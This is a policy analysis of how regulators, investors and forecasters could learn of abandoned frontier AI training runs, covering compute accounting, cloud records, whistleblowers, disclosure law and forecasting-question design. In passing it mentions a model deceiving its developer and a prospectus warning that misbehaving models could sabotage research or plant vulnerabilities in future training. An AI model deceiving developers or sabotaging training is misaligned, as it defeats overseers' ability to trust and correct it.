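| Reports from staff | What a run was for and why it stopped | Potentially the best source |

The easiest check is to have the developer estimate its training compute in two ways and compare the results. The two estimates normally agree to within a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a more than tenfold difference as evidence of a breach. They acknowledge that this check cannot detect fraud, because the developer supplies both sets of figures.

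Outsiders do worse when they have to make the estimates themselves. Epoch AI estimated from GPT-4.5's test scores that training it took 6.4 × 10^25 operations. But in its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the run occupied 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, the chips would have performed between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 operations. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-4.5 passed the US threshold, although OpenAI could tell from its own logs.

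A more detailed notice would be easier to check. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers give the Commission:

- the number and type of chips for each phase of training
- how efficiently they expect the chips to work
- the method and assumptions behind the estimate of training compute
- the shortest and longest time the run might take
- the main milestones and the expected completion date.

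The Commission's guidelines ask every developer only for the estimate and the method. The expected completion date would be particularly useful for finding abandoned runs, because officials would know when to ask what had happened. Erben and colleagues also mention having developers predict a model's test results from early evaluations, before full training begins, which is close to stating a target. They present this as a way to judge whether a developer understands its model, but it would also leave a forecast on file.

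Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster, such as the number of chips in use, their efficiency and the total running time, instead of a log from every chip. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so individual logs would be very hard to use.

### Accounting for a cluster's time

Suppose a regulator knows that a developer's cluster performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the cluster can supply:

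4 × 10^19 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

The developer has declared one run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That leaves 1.9 × 10^26, or 61 per cent of the total, unexplained. The developer may have used them for experiments, for generating data or for serving customers. It may also have begun another large run and not reported it.

The unexplained 61 per cent is lower than the usual share for a whole company. At OpenAI in 2024, about 90 per cent of R&D computing went on something other than the final runs of released models. A developer may well keep its largest cluster for large runs, so company-wide figures are only a loose guide to how that cluster is used. Even so, a regulator could not treat 61 per cent as evidence of a hidden run.

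The regulator may not know the cluster's speed precisely either. The figure of 4 × 10^19 operations per second is based on the chips achieving about 40 per cent of their peak. At 30 per cent, the cluster would supply 2.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, and at 50 per cent it would supply 3.8 × 10^26. The difference of 1.5 × 10^26, which comes from uncertainty about speed alone, is larger than a run at the US threshold.

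Records of individual jobs would help much more. They might show the following:

| Days | What the cluster was doing | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1–35 | One job on all the chips, which the developer declared | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 36–65 | One job on all the chips, which the developer did not declare | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 66–90 | Thousands of small jobs | 0.9 × 10^26 |

The second job would justify questioning the developer. According to Erben and colleagues, tens of thousands of chips working together over a fast network for a long period are evidence of a large training run. The job might still have an innocent explanation, such as a long test of new hardware. The records also would not show how well the model performed.

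An independent auditor could make this comparison without handing the logs to the government. Illinois's auditors and the outside assessors in the proposed FRONTIER Act would have broad access to company records, but their job is to check safety commitments. A legislature that wanted them to look for missing runs would have to tell them to compare the declared runs with the hours the cluster was in use.

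Stronger technical checks may become possible. Erben and colleagues describe a proposal in which chips would record their own activity, and regulators would inspect the logs and track where the chips go. The technology did not exist in 2025, and it would need cooperation from governments, chipmakers and cloud companies around the world.

### Reports from cloud companies

Many developers rent some or all of their chips, and a regulator could compare their reports with the usage data that cloud companies already keep for billing and maintenance. OpenAI owned few chips in 2024 and relied on cloud companies. SpaceX now rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI.

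The US government came close to collecting some of this information. On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department announced the proposed rule on cloud companies that the 2023 order had called for (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests*, 2024). The rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. Their reports on foreign customers' training runs would have had to include information about the run itself, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra.

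This rule differed from the other reporting duties because someone other than the developer would have done the reporting. The US government might therefore have had a record of a run even if a foreign developer abandoned it. But the rule would not have covered runs by OpenAI, Anthropic or any other American customer, and it applied only to models that could be used for cyberattacks.

The government does not appear to have finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 order that was the basis for reporting training runs. The proposal also implemented a 2021 order on foreign cyberattacks, but that order is a better basis for the identity checks than for reports on AI training.

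Europe would find it harder to impose such a duty. Erben and colleagues note that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments to cooperate or would have to enforce its law abroad. They suggest that developers could instead volunteer to ask their cloud companies for records to prove compliance. An honest developer could use these records to support its figures, but one hiding a run would have no reason to ask for them.

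Cloud records are also less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, because a regulator would be comparing two sets of figures from the same source. Google, for example, both develops models and sells cloud computing.

### What employees can reveal

Engineers and managers know what a run was for, what they expected from it and why they stopped it, none of which appears in cluster records. Staff at a cloud company may also notice a large job that a customer has not declared. Erben and colleagues describe a programme that would let both groups report violations securely and anonymously, with protection against retaliation. They leave open whether existing EU law does enough.

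The AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. But if a court decided that developers need not report a model before release, keeping quiet about an abandoned run would not be a breach, and an employee who revealed it might not be protected. California's whistleblower clause has a similar gap. A clear duty to report the start and end of a run would also help whistleblowers, because concealing a run would become a violation they could report.

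A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for employees to share information with outsiders. On 9 October 2026 the company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

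OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, examine internal records about the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak, the technical contact for that investigation, wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally, and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. He said he had never shared its intellectual property. Wang said the stated reason for her dismissal was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to revoke that access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports these accounts.

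OpenAI denies punishing them for their views. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo the company shared with NPR, a research leader agreed with their recommendations, including continued work with outside researchers, and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment.

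The public evidence does not show which account is right, and neither side has said that the dispute involved an unreported training run. A company can have good reasons to control access to email and technical secrets. But the three researchers warned that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and the dismissals could have that effect even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an outside evaluator have a strong incentive to say little.

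A law that protects reports to officials might not cover conversations with METR, a nonprofit. If a regulator wanted auditors or evaluators to look for unreported runs, the law would have to specify what employees may show them, including records of runs the company had stopped.

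## Would the public and forecasters learn of it?

Outsiders would rarely learn of an abandoned run or a missed target from an official report. US and EU laws keep most of what officials might hear about unreleased models confidential, and the documents companies must publish mainly describe safety procedures and released products. Anthropic now has public shareholders and must disclose some information to them too, but it would probably have to disclose a failure only if the consequences for the business were serious. Forecasters can still pose questions about abandoned runs by asking what the public will have heard by a certain date.

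### What US officials may publish

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed quarterly notices in 2024 but would have treated every submission as confidential under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, according to the Federal Register. That section, as published on govinfo, protects anything the president deems confidential and anything a company asks officials to keep confidential. Officials may publish such information only if the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

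A company therefore only has to request confidentiality. Officials don't weigh the request against the public's interest in knowing how AI research is going, and the risk of prosecution gives them good reason to say nothing in doubtful cases.

A journalist who requested the notices under the Freedom of Information Act would probably be refused. The Act exempts information that another statute requires the government to withhold, and section 705(d) appears to require withholding the notices. The Act also exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A start notice sent to BIS would have met both conditions.

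A total is easier to release because it need not reveal any one company's answers. BIS published its estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It could perhaps also have published the number of runs reported each quarter, but the proposal did not commit it to doing so.

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill now before Congress, would make more information public, but little of it about training runs. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would require publication of large developers' yearly audit reports, with redactions. The government would also keep a public register of developers, but not of their training runs.

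If the Secretary of Commerce suspended development of a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, Congress would receive the emergency order and a report every six months on the use of this power. The developer could challenge the order in a federal court in Washington, where filings are normally public unless a judge seals them. Outsiders would have a fair chance of hearing about a run that the government stopped, but very little chance if a company stopped the run because the model was weak.

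### California's annual reports

California's most useful information about unreleased models is in the summaries of internal-use risks that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. The public cannot request these summaries, and even within the office only staff with a specific need to know may see them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The office or the attorney general may share reports of safety incidents more widely, with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains, but those reports are also exempt from public-records requests.

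From 1 January 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must send them another on reports from whistleblowers. Both must be anonymised and contain only aggregated information, and neither has to cover training runs or the internal-use summaries.

An abandoned run could appear in the incident report if it ended after a model had deceived its developer in a dangerous way. Developers must state whether an incident involved internal use, so the office could report, for example, that two of the three incidents it reviewed did. Readers would not learn which companies were involved or whether any had stopped training. A count of zero would also be weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong. Singer and colleagues write that one of the tasks California still faces is getting enough information about serious incidents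 to the government.

A developer may black out trade secrets or security details in the documents it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore tell that something is missing, which they can't tell when a run goes unreported. But these documents are safety frameworks and reports on released models, so a run that produced nothing has no such document.

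### The European list

The AI Act's public list of systemic-risk models could contain very little information, even before the Commission removes confidential material. Article 52, as the European Commission reproduces it, sets no date for the first version and does not specify what each entry must contain, so a list with only the names of models and companies would comply.

In principle, the list could include models that are still in training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* tells developers to notify the Commission "when developing a model with systemic risk", so officials may know of a model well before its release. If the list gave the date of each notification, a forecaster could look for models that had been listed for a year without reaching the market, though some of those would have been abandoned or shelved.

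The Commission is unlikely to reveal that much. At a press briefing on 11 September 2026, it would not discuss which versions of AI models were available in the EU, according to a report by the German technology site heise cited in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Officials who are reluctant to discuss models that customers can already use are unlikely to want to name models still in training.

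A forecaster who wants to use the list should first check what is online and save a dated copy. If a model were missing, it would be hard to tell why, because its developer may not have notified the Commission or may have claimed confidentiality, or officials may not have updated the page yet. Anyone in the EU can also request the Commission's documents under a 2001 regulation, but officials can refuse to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

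Outsiders can do much more when the documents are public. The AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and in August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin tried to count them. It found 39 and judged that another 20 models lacked one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). It also graded 38 summaries, which averaged about a C for transparency and lower for usefulness. The lab could identify missing summaries because it knew which models companies had released. Nobody can do the same for abandoned training runs without a public list of the runs that companies start.

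### What a listed company must tell investors

Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading in November. Listed companies have to publish regular accounts and describe the main risks to their business, but they don't have to announce every failure. Whether they must disclose a failure depends largely on whether it is "material". In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court defined a material fact as one that a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider important. The court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether an uncertain event is material depends on how probable it is and how much it would affect the company.

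The cost of a failed run would seldom be enough. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $125 million on a large cluster. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (discussed in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so the run would cost about 0.7 per cent of that.

A delay to the next product could matter far more. Suppose a failed run creates a 30 per cent chance of a delay that would reduce the company's value by 10 per cent. The expected loss is 3 per cent, which many investors would want to know about. If the company has a second model almost ready, the chance of such a delay might be only 2 per cent and the expected loss 0.2 per cent. The same failed run could therefore be material at one company and not at another. It is least likely to be material at a company like Google or Meta, where AI models are only part of a very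 large business.

A company can also keep quiet about some material facts for a while. US rules list the events that a company must announce within four business days, such as a change of auditor or a material cyberattack, but the list does not include a failed research project. Quarterly and annual reports must discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to materially affect the business. But in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule unless it made a statement misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, can still act against a company that leaves out required information.

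The law is stricter about the document a company uses to sell its shares for the first time. Investors can sue if it omits a material fact that it had to contain, even if nothing it says is misleading. Anthropic therefore had a stronger legal reason to disclose a serious training failure from before its listing than it has to disclose one that happens next year.

After the listing, a half-truth is the greater danger for a company. If an executive told investors that the next model was on schedule after managers had stopped the run meant to produce it, investors could sue the company. Warnings about risk can also lead to lawsuits. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had reported no material changes to its risks after finding a security flaw in one of its products. By the same reasoning, a company should not warn that a large run might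 fail if one already has and the failure is material.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that warnings fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages of Anthropic's prospectus. Some concern training directly. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, and the company warns that misbehaving models could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. Investors can learn from this warning how a run might go wrong, but not how many runs have. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also states that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, so publication doesn't mean an official has checked whether it omits failures.

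Silence is easier to interpret when everyone knows that a result exists, as a dispute about Anthropic's prospectus shows. The document lacked full results for the quarter that ended on 30 September, and some people accused Anthropic of hiding them. Mowshowitz argued that 26 days was too short to prepare the figures to the required standard and that they would probably appear in the next version. People could have this argument because quarters end on fixed dates and companies must report on them, but training runs have no such schedule.

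Other companies' filings can reveal how much computing power a developer has. According to *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis by the share-trading platform Augment, SpaceX's prospectus disclosed that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for exclusive use of a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip delivered as much useful computation as the H100s in the earlier examples, the site could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 13 days. A forecaster can conclude that Anthropic is able to make many large runs, but can't tell how many it has made or how they ended.

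### Leaks and outside estimates

Most of what the public knows about failed runs has come from journalists. Reports on OpenAI's Arrakis appeared a few months after the project ended, and reports on Meta's Behemoth appeared while the company was still deciding what to do with it. Both companies have thousands of employees and attract a lot of reporters. A smaller laboratory, or one in a country where employees risk more by talking, could abandon a similar run without anyone outside hearing of it. A count of failed runs based on press reports will therefore be too low, and will make heavily covered companies look less reliable than the rest.

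Leaks also tend to describe what went wrong without giving the training compute, and outside estimates may not supply it. Epoch AI's figures leave it unclear whether even GPT-4.5, a released model, passed the US threshold. An abandoned model has no public test scores, so Epoch AI would need a leaked compute figure or details of the cluster and the length of the run.

### Should the reports be public?

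If laws kept fewer of these reports secret, forecasters would know more, but so would competitors. A start notice could reveal a developer's schedule and spending. A closing report could save other companies from repeating an expensive mistake, which would benefit AI research as a whole but not the developer that paid for the mistake.

This objection is strong if notices are public from the first day. It is much weaker if the public sees only a single line two years later, giving the developer, the planned and actual training compute, and whether the run was finished. That line would not explain the design or why a run failed. US law already reflects the fact that some secrets lose their value with time. One research statute, 15 USC 5308 (text on OpenJurist), limits the protection of certain results to at most five years.

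Foreign governments might also use a register to decide which companies to spy on. That is a good reason to leave out of it the location of clusters and any description of their security, both of which the 2023 executive order required companies to report. It is a weaker reason to hide that a run took place, because intelligence agencies can already study satellite images of data centres, and SpaceX's investors received a chip count and the name of a city.

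Public notices could also speed up competition. A company that saw a rival begin a run three times the size of its own might start its next one early and cut short its safety tests. But companies already feel this pressure without a register. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not succeed in using AI to improve AI. Secrecy can also make a rival look further ahead than it is. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, until satellite photographs helped show that it had very few. News that a competitor had abandoned a run could give a cautious company a reason to slow down. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger in AI.

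Publication might also discourage ambitious experiments. Dahm and colleagues' model of drug trials predicts that companies will pay less for a trial if everyone can see that it took place. Managers of a listed AI company might choose a conventional design over a bold one if a failure would lower the share price. They might also disguise failures. A company that had planned a run of 3 × 10^26 operations could stop at 1.8 × 10^26 and call the weak model finished rather than abandoned. The entry should therefore give both the planned and the actual training compute.

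A government could choose among several degrees of openness:

| What the government publishes | What rivals could learn | What forecasters could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Named start notices at once | The size of each run and roughly when to expect the model | Which runs to watch |
| Named outcomes after two years | That an old attempt failed | How often each developer fails, but too late for current questions |
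| Yearly totals | Little, unless there are very few runs | The overall failure rate |
| Nothing, with closing reports for the regulator only | Nothing, unless the reports leak | Nothing directly |

Yearly totals could reveal information about individual developers because there are so few of them. If there are four developers and the total shows one abandoned run, each of the three that finished its runs knows that one of the other three failed. A rumour about a late product might then be enough to identify it. A total of zero would show that none of the four had abandoned a run. Officials could reduce the problem by combining two or three years in each published total.

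The totals would also take time to become informative. Suppose 11 runs end in one year and developers abandon three of them. The failure rate is 27 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval extends from 6 to 61 per cent. After five such years, with 15 failures in 55 runs, the interval would narrow to about 16 to 41 per cent. Even the first year's figure would be better than the present evidence, which consists of the failures that happened to leak.

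Showing closing reports only to the regulator would avoid most of the objections and let officials notice when a company's public claims did not match its record. But everyone else would depend on what officials chose to disclose. Publishing yearly totals, and named outcomes after two years, seems a better compromise, because the delay would protect most commercially valuable information and researchers could eventually check the totals themselves.

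### A question that may never resolve

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets work best with facts that somebody will publish on a known date. Traders could react to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as soon as Bloomberg reported it, and Mowshowitz put the resulting fall in the company's value on prediction markets at about 4 per cent. An abandoned run is a much harder subject. Consider this question:

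"Will a developer abandon a run above 10^26 operations in 2027?"

The people who know the answer work for the developers, and the question does not specify who decides the result or how long they should wait before deciding. "Abandon" might or might not include a run that managers have paused for six months. "Above 10^26 operations" could refer to the planned size or to the amount completed before the run stopped. The planned size makes more sense because developers may stop a failing run early.

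Three public cases are the kind of event the question is about, but none would have been a clear "yes" under this wording. Meta postponed Behemoth's release, which is not the same as abandoning it, and the model had used only about half the threshold. OpenAI described the reinforcement learning runs it stopped in August 2026 as paused. OpenAI did cancel Arrakis, but an organiser would still have needed to establish how large the run was meant to be.

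Most organisers would eventually resolve the question as "no" if they heard nothing, and this changes what a forecaster should answer. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that some developer abandons such a run in 2027. If it happens, there is a 30 per cent chance that reliable reports appear in time, and half of such reports contain enough evidence about the run's size. The chance of a "yes" is then

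0.60 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.09

or 9 per cent. Many platforms score forecasts by the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with lower scores being better. When the question resolves as "no", a forecaster who answered 60 per cent gets 0.36, and one who answered 9 per cent gets 0.008. The first may have understood AI development perfectly well, but the question rewarded the second for predicting what journalists would find out.

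Cancelling the question when there is no evidence would be worse. Organisers would then resolve it only when somebody reported an abandoned run, because nobody can prove that no developer abandoned one. Every resolved question would be a "yes", so forecasters would score best by answering close to 100 per cent, however unlikely the event was.

A better version asks about the public evidence openly:

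"Will a listed source report by 31 March 2028 that, during 2027, a developer permanently stopped a training run it had planned to exceed 10^26 operations?"

The rules could be as follows:

- **Sources:** a statement by the developer, a company filing with the SEC, a publication by a US or EU regulator, or an article in Reuters, Bloomberg, the Financial Times or The Information that cites documents or at least two people with direct knowledge.
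- **Permanently stopped:** the source reports that the developer cancelled the run, or that it had done no further training for at least 180 days and had no plan to resume. A run that restarts from a checkpoint does not count.
- **Size:** the source gives the planned training compute, or Epoch AI's database gives a central estimate of it above 10^26 on 31 March 2028. The organiser saves a copy of the entry that day.
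- **Silence:** if no listed source has reported such a run by the deadline, the answer is "no", which means only that the sources did not report one.

The three months after the end of 2027 allow for late reports, but the history of Arrakis suggests that some would still miss the deadline. The organiser could ask the same question with a deadline of 31 December 2029. Comparing the two results over many such questions would show how long failures stay hidden.

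Lowering the reporting threshold to 10^25 FLOP would probably make the public and forecasters more likely to learn of a large training run. That threshold matches the EU's for notification and would cover a model of Behemoth's size. Errors of a factor of two in outside estimates would also matter less, since many of the largest runs are well above it.

Other forecasting questions can rely on official publications if they include an answer for non-publication. One example is "How many critical safety incidents will California's first annual report under SB 53 count?", with a deadline of 30 June 2027 and the options "none", "one to five", "more than five" and "no public report by the deadline". A question about the number of models on the European Commission's list could include the option "no list available". Forecasters could then make separate predictions about whether officials will publish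 and what the publication will contain.
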